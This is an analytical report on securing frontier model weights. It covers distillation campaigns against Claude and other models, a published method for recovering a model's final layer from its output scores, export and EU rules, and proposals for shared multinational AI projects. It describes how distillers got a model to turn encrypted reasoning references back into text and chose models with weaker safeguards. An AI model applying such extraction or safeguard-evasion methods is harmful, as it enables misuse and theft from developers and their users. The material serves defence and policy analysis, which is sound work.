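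A student model learns only what the prompts draw out of the teacher. It doesn't get the teacher's weights or training code, and it may not get the safety training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers hardly mention those subjects. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer.

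### Recovering actual weights through the service

Outsiders have also recovered real weights by querying a model, but only a small part of them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Their method relies on the last step of the calculation, where a language model turns an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

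*z* = *Wh*

*W* is the last layer of weights and *z* is the list of scores. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every possible *z* is a combination of only *d* basic patterns. Someone who collects more than *d* lists of scores can count the patterns to find *d*, then work out *W* up to an unknown linear transformation. The services did not publish full lists of scores, so Carlini's team reconstructed them with a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more likely.

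The team recovered the last layer of OpenAI's small Ada and Babbage models for under $20. It also found *d* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Matthew Finlayson and colleagues recovered another geometric property of the final layers of small models, but judged their method infeasible for models of commercial size.

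The earlier layers are much harder to recover because their calculations are not linear. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 and a hidden dimension *d* of 10,000, the last layer would hold 2 billion weights, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Nobody seems to have publicly recovered a whole frontier model this way. Smuggling the weights out in replies could yield the whole file, but the attacker would have to break in first.

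### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report covers later campaigns and adds Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the companies accused.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When | Main targets |
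|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 | Reasoning; grading answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 | Coding, computer use, vision |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 | Coding and tool use |
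| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Reasoning; cleaning training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Rewriting and grading users' coding sessions |

These figures count exchanges, which are not necessarily training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of Claude's answers to their own customers. Still, Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models.

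Other developers report similar attempts. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation that had been extracting hidden reasoning since early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

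Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly reached it through resellers known as "transfer stations". These resellers run thousands of accounts using false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime bought such conversations, and Anthropic believes MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company to collect them.

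Anthropic noticed the campaigns through accounts that shared payment methods, synchronized their requests and repeated similar prompts tens of thousands of times. It linked the campaigns to companies through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

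Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls that would hold back its competitors. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was released until later in 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its models, in which case the advisory's dates are wrong.

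DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The three companies accused in February had not replied when TechInformed reported on those allegations. China's commerce ministry did respond. It called the charges groundless and said distillation is a neutral, common technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

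The last point has some support. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). However, Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so this required no fake accounts. The ministry's argument is a good defence of distillation in general, but not of the alleged fraud.

### Defences and their costs

**Identity checks** make new accounts harder to create. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or access from a blocked country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which burdens honest students and small companies. The checks do little against the use of keys stolen from genuine customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched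 to another pool.

**Rate limits** cap how many requests one account can make in a given period. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A limit might catch that, though it would also hinder programmers whose AI agents make hundreds of requests a day. Moonshot's relay would have stayed under almost any limit because it spread almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

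**Pattern detection** works better because it examines accounts together. The developer has to keep and inspect enough traffic to see the pattern, which reduces honest customers' privacy somewhat. It can also mistake a large company with many similar requests for a distiller. Detection is unlikely to work against bought transcripts, since the original conversations came from real users. Martindale (2026) also considers them harder to stop than direct attacks in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

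**Hiding the reasoning** reduces how much a copying model can learn from each answer. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning and stores the full version behind an encrypted reference. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

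OpenAI reports progress against such tricks. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). If the lower rate held in a campaign of 3 million attempts a day, about 6,000 would still succeed each day. Attackers could also still train on the final answers. Honest users lose a way to check how the model reached its conclusion. Anthropic's newer protection also stops new accounts on its programming interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some developers have good reasons to do.

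**Sharing alerts** helps because distillers use the same resellers and move between developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Anthropic said partners' observations had helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. But if one company wrongly flags a customer, that customer may lose access to several services at once.

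The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. This seems a poor choice for a model that hospitals use, because a doctor whose account looked suspicious could receive a worse answer without knowing it. The agencies also say that distillers test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

### One model behind several front doors

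Suppose five members share a central model and each sells access in its home market. If four check every customer and the fifth accepts any email address and payment card, a distiller will use the fifth. Z.ai made a similar choice when it wanted to copy cyber abilities. After Anthropic's safeguards degraded its results from Fable, its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

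Partners can weaken access controls even when the developer's own are strict. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biologists in blocked countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered a service that retained no data. A consortium would therefore need some controls that apply to every member's customers.

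| Control | What members must share | What each member can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A minimum standard, a ban on unapproved resale and a list of banned customers | Which national documents or registers to use |
| Rate limits | One total per customer across all members | Lower limits and prices |
| Pattern detection | Central monitoring of accounts, payments and timing | Review of sensitive prompts by its own cleared staff |
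| Hidden reasoning | The same protection at every entry point | Extra restrictions |
| Alerts | A reporting deadline and the power to suspend an account everywhere | Help and appeals for customers |

Rate limits would be hard to share because the members would have to recognise the same customer under different national identity systems. Central monitoring would also miss a defence ministry's traffic if the ministry refused to let the other members see it. The ministry could have a separate allowance and its own monitors, but the other members would have to trust those monitors' reports.

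None of this does much to stop a member from distilling the model. A member that runs its own portal can save every answer its citizens receive, without fake accounts or stolen cards. If a ministry's 10,000 employees each asked ten questions a day, the ministry could collect 800,000 answers in eight working days, as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its student models. A usage limit low enough to prevent that would make the model nearly useless to the ministry, so the members would have to agree in advance whether they may train their own models on the answers.

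## Laws on holding weights and moving them across borders

Members can agree on who may use the model or train on its answers, but they also have to obey the law wherever they keep a copy. In January 2025 the US government put the weights of the largest closed models under export control. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it formally repealed in November 2026. The remaining laws mainly cover how developers protect their models and what they must report after a theft. They provide little guidance for cases where several institutions hold copies of the same model.

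### The US export rule of January 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS argued that sending an advanced model abroad adds some risk of theft, even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally. But it also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it chose licences and storage conditions over a ban.

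The control applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single arithmetic steps), according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that threshold.

The threshold could also rise, because BIS exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open-weight model. If matching it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ was exempt. A model made by further training an open-weight model was controlled if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains.

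Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, to move them between two foreign countries, or to transfer them from one organisation to another within a foreign country. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips under US export control. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside a list of 19 places. The full text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. The list includes the Netherlands but not Poland, Switzerland or India.

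Recipients with headquarters in a listed place could use an exception and receive weights without a licence. They could store them in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China. The site had to meet these conditions, among others:

- It met FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified government data, and nine further controls from NIST's catalogue. An assessor accredited by the US programme certified this every year.
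- The weights were on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator worked out how much output each route to the weights legitimately needed, and capped it at that rate.
- Any route fast enough to extract the weights within six months offered only a narrow service, such as answering prompts. For a two-terabyte model, this meant anything faster than about one megabit per second.
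- The operator had procedures to prevent the seizure of chips.
- Nobody who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country could enter unescorted.

These conditions were less strict than the SL5 draft and poorly suited to a consortium. The ban on former government staff did not cover people who had worked for an allied intelligence service, and procedures against seizure would do little to stop the host country's own government. It is also unclear whether a project partner sharing a server would have counted as another organisation.

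### From non-enforcement to repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the storage conditions above. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

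The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the old rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. In it, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the old rule. The repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

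As of December 2026, the United States therefore has no export licence requirement specific to weights. General bans on dealing with sanctioned parties and helping foreign weapons programmes still apply. Sending software abroad, or letting people abroad download it, still counts as an export, even when it needs no licence. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that letting foreigners use software on an American server has historically not counted as an export if they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A foreign member that only sends prompts to a model in the United States probably meets these conditions.

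The November rule does tighten controls on computing power. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres networked to work as a unit count together, so a consortium that rented out spare capacity to Chinese-owned companies would have to add up what all its linked sites supplied.

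### Foreign nationals inside the United States

Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The January 2025 rule waived the licence for weights if the person was a "permanent regular employee" of a company with headquarters in a listed place. An Indian citizen on OpenAI's permanent staff would have needed no licence, but a scientist on a six-month secondment from a partner government might not have qualified for the waiver.

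Because the repeal removed the weights category, both could probably now work with the weights in California without an export licence. Export law may still restrict other technology they would see there, such as chip designs. But members can no longer use it as a ready-made test of who may handle the weights, so they have to rely on their own vetting.

### What the EU expects providers to resist

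The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

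The code's security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), leaves much of the choice of attackers to each provider, which sets a "Security Goal" specifying whom its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outsiders and "other expected threat actors". Because the code does not name states, a provider might try to exclude the most capable intelligence agencies, as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard. The provider would have to justify that choice given its models' current and expected capabilities.

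A consortium that counted its own member states among the attackers it defends against would have to report this to the EU's AI Office. Members might prefer to write only "insiders".

The measures fall into four main groups, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025): reducing the risk from software vulnerabilities, preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but must justify the change to the AI Office. The provider's report must also explain how far its defences match international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's report on weights as an example. If outside experts have reviewed the provider's security, the report includes their findings as far as confidentiality allows.

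These duties last until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The duties do not apply if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The old US control had a similar exemption. Both exemptions make sense because a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. But a consortium might still want to protect an older model, for instance if a member has trained it further on confidential medical records.

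The code also requires providers to give independent evaluators access to their models, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluators can use an online connection, visit the provider's premises or work on hardware the provider supplies, so they do not need their own copy of the weights. For a consortium, an online connection or a visit would be safer than sending more hardware to another country.

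### When a theft has to be reported

The EU code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, and two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Theft of frontier weights would almost certainly count as a serious breach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It requires a report when someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency secretly copied the weights, the developer might never have to report it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered the theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.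 Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so it too may not require developers to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

| Law or code | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Providers that have signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
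| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

California also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write one document for both California and the EU, though METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either.

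All three sets of rules apply to whoever develops or offers the model, so an institution that only stores a copy has no duty to report a theft under them. If several institutions train a model together without forming a company, each may count as a developer in California. In the EU, the provider is whoever offers the model under its own name, so a consortium whose members each sell it under their own brand could have several providers. In either case, the members would need to agree on who files the report, or each might assume that another had done it.

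### A model trained in California, with copies in the Netherlands and Japan

Suppose an American, a Dutch and a Japanese institution jointly own a company in California. The company trains a closed model there with 10²⁷ operations, sells access to it in the EU and has signed the EU code. It wants to put one copy at the Dutch partner's site and another at the Japanese partner's. The table compares the US permissions it would have needed under the January 2025 rule with those it needs now.

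| Step | Under the January 2025 rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese engineers work on the weights in California | No licence for permanent employees; doubtful for people on secondment | Probably no licence |
| The partners send prompts to the model in California | Allowed | Probably not an export if they cannot download the software |
| A copy goes to each partner | No licence if the sites met the storage conditions | No licence specific to weights |
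| The Dutch partner trains its copy further and sends the result to Japan | The same conditions, since the rule covered modified versions | No licence specific to weights |
| The Dutch partner gives a copy to a Dutch ministry | The same conditions, even though the copy stays in the country | No licence specific to weights |
| An Indian institution joins and wants a copy | Refusal likely | No licence specific to weights |

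The case in the last row would have been a problem even before anyone sent a copy to India. The rule depended on where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered, but a company owned equally by four institutions has no such parent. BIS might have treated the company as American, or refused to do so because of its Indian owner. A future US government could bring back a similar rule, so the members would be wise to write down in advance what would then happen to copies abroad.

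The two copies also need chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore or Brazil, but not to the Netherlands or Japan. The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls, which the partners would have to check before sending a copy on to a third country.

With the US storage conditions gone, the main written standard for protecting the copies is the EU code. It covers a model throughout its life and makes no exception for copies outside the EU, so the company would have to protect the Japanese copy too. But the code refers to the provider's own physical infrastructure, and the Japanese partner owns the building, so it is unclear how far the company would be responsible for the guards and locks there. If the Dutch partner used its copy only for defence, the company's duty to protect that copy would be even less clear, because the AI Act does not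 apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Suppose thieves copy the weights in Japan on 1 March. The Japanese partner notices on 3 March but tells the company only on 20 March. The company could argue that it has until 25 March to inform the AI Office, because it could not report a theft it didn't know about. The AI Office might reply that a partner's knowledge counts as the company's own, making the deadline 8 March. California law would not require a report unless someone had died or been injured.

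None of these rules would require anyone to tell the Dutch partner about a theft, even though it might be running the same software with the same flaw. The three institutions would need to put that duty in their own contract. A similar duty in Urenco's treaty was not enough on its own, so the contract should require notice within a set number of hours after the host first suspects a theft, with a penalty for missing the deadline.

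## Proposals for a joint project: central access or licensed copies

The United States no longer has an export licence specific to model weights, so the members of a consortium would have to settle among themselves who may hold a copy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed that the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies train frontier models together. Belfield suggested that members could then query the models through one central service, or that the project could send the weights to licensed bodies in each country. Nobody has set up such a project, so the arguments about its security rest mostly on analogies with enriched uranium, intelligence alliances and a fighter jet.

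### One service or a copy for each country

The likely members of Belfield's proposed project include the United Kingdom, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. They would start with a pilot in which they buy the next generation of AI chips, build one large cluster and train one model.

Belfield considers central access safer because it lowers the risk of theft and misuse. Under licensing, a company or public agency in each country would receive the weights, fine-tune the model (train it further for particular uses) and offer it to users there. He gives efficiency and shorter delays as reasons to license. Shorter delays are a weak reason, since a signal crosses the Atlantic and back in about a tenth of a second and many models take far longer to answer. He also expects that members may simply want the weights, and that desire would probably matter more.

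| | Central service | Licensed copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the weights are** | At the project's own site or sites | Also with licensees in the member countries |
| **Who could read a ministry's questions** | The central operator, unless confidential computing prevents it | The licensee at home |
| **Who can cut a member off** | Whoever runs the service | Nobody, unless the copy needs a key from abroad |
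| **How a member can adapt the model** | Only as far as the service allows | By training its own copy |
| **What a member loses by leaving** | The model | Future versions |

A government that runs its hospitals on the model wants access that its partners cannot withdraw, but the partners want to be able to withdraw access from a member that leaks. Probably no arrangement could fully satisfy both.

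In an earlier paper on computing power, Belfield and his co-authors called the secure transfer of weights "an extremely challenging problem". They thought it would require, at a minimum, extremely strong security at every licensed body, as well as protections against misuse. Moving the weights is manageable, because a courier can carry an encrypted drive and the key can be sent later. Protecting them while the licensee uses them is harder. A host that only answers prompts can run one approved program for months, but a licensee that fine-tunes has to change its training code often, and someone would have to check each change for a way to copy the weights. Each fine-tuned version would also need protection against theft.

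### Why a copied file is not like missing uranium

Belfield compares licensing to having a central plant make low-enriched uranium and ship it securely to nuclear power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the stations so that nobody diverts the material. He suggests that a similar agency for AI could oversee the joint project, the transfers and the licensees. It would watch for copying and for fine-tuning that gives the model dangerous abilities.

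The comparison with uranium works well for fine-tuning. Low-enriched uranium can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and a licensee might likewise have to train a model further before it became dangerous. In both cases, inspectors can look for the equipment and activity that the extra step requires.

Nuclear inspectors compare the fuel that arrived with the fuel that is still there, and a shortfall suggests a diversion. This method works badly for detecting copied weights, because the original file stays in place when a licensee copies it and the records still balance. Belfield asks for monitoring against copying but doesn't address this difference.

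Uranium also gets used up. A power station has to refuel every year or two, so a supplier can punish a cheat by stopping deliveries. Weights don't wear out, but models fall behind newer ones, so the project could punish a dishonest licensee by withholding the next model. Belfield's wider plan would also deny advanced chips to states that broke the rules, but either penalty depends on someone noticing the copy.

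Inspectors would have to check every place where copying could happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the weights in a small number of places, such as the data centre where the model was trained and perhaps a few others. Another party would need to verify that the security at those sites holds against insiders. Ten licensees, each with a backup site, would keep the weights in far more places than the paper recommends.

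Better hardware might eventually make the uranium comparison more accurate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still ranks protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Even the most advanced confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The agenda suggests that hardware built specifically to keep custody of weights could help states verify each other's commitments. If the weights could not leave such a device, inspectors could count the devices and treat a missing one with the same suspicion as missing nuclear fuel.

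### American sites with American guards

Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have the US national security community run their physical, cyber and personnel security. He thought spreading the computing across several countries would weaken security and make monitoring harder. The US government would probably make the main decisions after consulting the other members, who could leave if they disagreed.

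These terms protect the weights from outsiders much better than they protect the other members from the United States, which would be the host, the chief guard and the most powerful partner. Belfield argues that the allies have leverage because they supply chipmaking equipment, talent and energy. That leverage is strongest before training, because a member that left afterwards would not have the finished model unless it already held a licensed copy.

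Belfield ranks his allied project against a purely national one and a private one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, and last on feasibility. It comes second on security. A national project ranks higher because it can impose strict standards on its own staff and sites, and a private one ranks lower because Belfield considers companies less secure than states.

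This ranking is Belfield's own judgement and does not show how large the gaps are. It also gives the allied project a single security rank, although central access and licensing carry very different risks. Suppose American agencies kept the yearly chance of theft at one site to 2 per cent, while a company with one site faced 10 per cent. If the project added five licensees, each guarded as well as the original site, the yearly chance of at least one theft would rise to about 11 per cent. These percentages are invented, and a real company keeps copies in several places, but licensing could erase the advantage that puts the allied project ahead.

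A national project could also have its weights stolen. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, studied a project under direct US government control and recommended a detailed plan for responding to such a theft. The members of a joint project would need to agree on such a plan in advance, including what to do if one of them was the thief.

Staffing would be harder for a joint project than for a national one. Belfield notes that many government facilities require staff to be citizens, and sometimes to have been born in the country. Staff there may work in rooms much like the SL5 draft's Red Zones and need permission to travel to conferences. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. A joint project would also have to drop the usual safeguard of requiring American citizenship, so that its partners' scientists could take part.

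### Whether more members mean more spies

The US government might object that every ally it admits gives foreign spies another way in. Belfield takes this seriously and cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. Fuchs was perhaps the project's most damaging spy. But Belfield points out that several of the other atomic spies were American, so the project would not have stayed secret even if excluding the British had kept Fuchs out.

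His main reply is that the United States already shares very sensitive material with its allies. It develops military technology with the members of NATO and of AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and Australia. It shares even more with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Canada and New Zealand. In each case, the allies have satisfied the United States that their security is good enough.

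This is reasonable evidence for Britain, Canada and Australia, but little evidence for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which belong to none of the three groups. Belfield wants them in the project partly because they are so important to the supply of chips. Intelligence partners can also decide report by report what to share, whereas licensing a copy of the weights gives a partner the whole model at once.

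The reply also assumes that the thief works for an adversary, but an ally might also want a copy for itself. As Belfield mentions, the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb after the war, although both had contributed research and scientists. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, with the help of people who had worked on the American one. An ally that fell out with a joint AI project could similarly have its returning researchers build its own system, and a copy of the weights would save them years of work.

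### What the F-35's tiers can and cannot do for weights

Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better model for his project than CERN, the European physics laboratory, because frontier AI is much more important militarily than particle physics. The United States led the F-35's development and sorted its partners into three tiers. A partner's tier reflected its financial contribution, how much technology it received, its ability to bid for subcontracts and its place in the queue for aircraft.

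The eight partner countries in the Joint Strike Fighter programme got much closer to its secrets than ordinary customers do. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, describes how they had their own staff inside the programme office, with access to programme information and contractors' data. GAO expected the transfers of sensitive technology to "push the boundaries of U.S. disclosure policy". It also warned that schedule pressure could lead officials to review export licences inadequately.

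GAO (2006) expected the Joint Strike Fighter programme to need far more export authorisations than earlier transfers of advanced military technology. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, officials decided which classified technology to release to partners as questions came up during development. This may work for an aircraft, which engineers finish part by part over many years. An AI project would have to decide before training who could receive the weights, because it would be hard to refuse a member that had already paid its share.

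In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system and did not deliver the jets Turkey had ordered, but Turkish staff kept the knowledge they had gained. An expelled member of an AI project might keep the model as well as the knowledge.

A partner with a fighter can fly it without knowing how to build one, much as the French company Orano can run sealed centrifuges, but a partner with readable weights can run, copy and alter the model. Tiers would therefore have to control who received weights at all. The lowest tier might only be able to send prompts, while the middle tier received the weights of older models and the top tier received those of the current one. The F-35's order of access carries over particularly well, since a model loses much of its value to a thief once better ones are available.

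### Keeping the strongest models in one place

The strictest plan would give members no copies of the most advanced models. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Its systems would have no connection to outside networks. Staff would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for leaking, and agreements would bar them from similar work after they left.

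The facility would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China, so that neither power would have to trust its rival as host. But Singapore would then have to guard the site against the intelligence services of the project's two most powerful members. The project's monopoly would also make the weights even more tempting to steal, since nobody could legally train a substitute.

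Hausenloy and colleagues argue that large projects can keep secrets, noting that the US military concealed the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military hid the project from the public, but Fuchs and others told the Soviet Union about it. For an AI project, keeping the weights from rival intelligence services matters far more than hiding the project's existence from the public.

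Under MAGIC, laboratories would no longer compete and members would lose much of their independence. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single site might slow safety research, and that wide membership may conflict with security. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would mean more places to guard. They would also let many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Countries outside the smaller group would have to trust it to share the benefits.

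The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would restrict copies only as models became more dangerous. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, described a mainly European institution that would change how it shared its most advanced models in three stages:

1. It publishes the weights while the risk is low.
2. When open release becomes too dangerous, it licenses the weights to qualified firms, which help pay for its research.
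3. When a model poses extreme security concerns, it keeps the weights and runs a central service.

This matches the protection to the danger better than a fixed rule would. It also requires someone to judge each model correctly before release, because the institution cannot recall published weights. A panel of independent experts would advise on these decisions, and representatives of the member countries would approve the important ones. Licence income could tempt them to stay in the second stage too long, although Petropoulos and colleagues think a central service could earn more than the cost of the research.

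The institution would have separate security tiers. Secure in-house teams would nearly always handle the sensitive research, while universities and companies could take part in the rest. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would get less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, then its access and finally its membership, but expelling it would not recover any copy of the technology.

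Under the plan, the institution would give up some openness, and its licensees would lose their independence at the third stage, when a firm that had built its business on last year's weights might only be able to rent this year's model. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, proposed up to five computing campuses joined by high-bandwidth links. The draft SL5 standard would forbid such links between weight enclaves, so the institution might also have to give up training across several campuses once its models needed SL5 protection. The Centre for Future Generations has since said that RAISE, an EU initiative for AI in science, could put the research-hub part of its plan into practice.

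### Access that nobody can withdraw

Other plans put more weight on independence than on control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and resources but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. The concern is that a foreign supplier could degrade its service to these countries or cut them off. The members would share a few core facilities and try to avoid using computing power in non-member countries.

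The blueprint lets the founders choose between licensing, a central service and open release, and assumes licensing only for illustration. Licensing fits its aim, since a country that holds a copy cannot easily lose access. But the blueprint has no plan for protecting the weights, even though it cites the strong security measures that the most advanced closed models require.

A partnership without the United States gives up the American agencies that would guard Belfield's clusters, and might have to defend its weights against those agencies. It would also depend on American chips, at least at first. Its members would need to build their own defences, and some have started. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, describes a joint research programme by its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to protect weights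 and other sensitive data.

Project Tapestry avoids most of the problem by giving every participant the model. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that supports open AI, held its first planning workshop in Paris in May 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a cycle of shared training:

1. Each participant, or node, receives the same base model.
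2. It trains the model on its own data, which can stay on its own computers.
3. It can send back the changes to the weights.
4. The project reviews the changes, combines those it accepts and distributes an improved base model.

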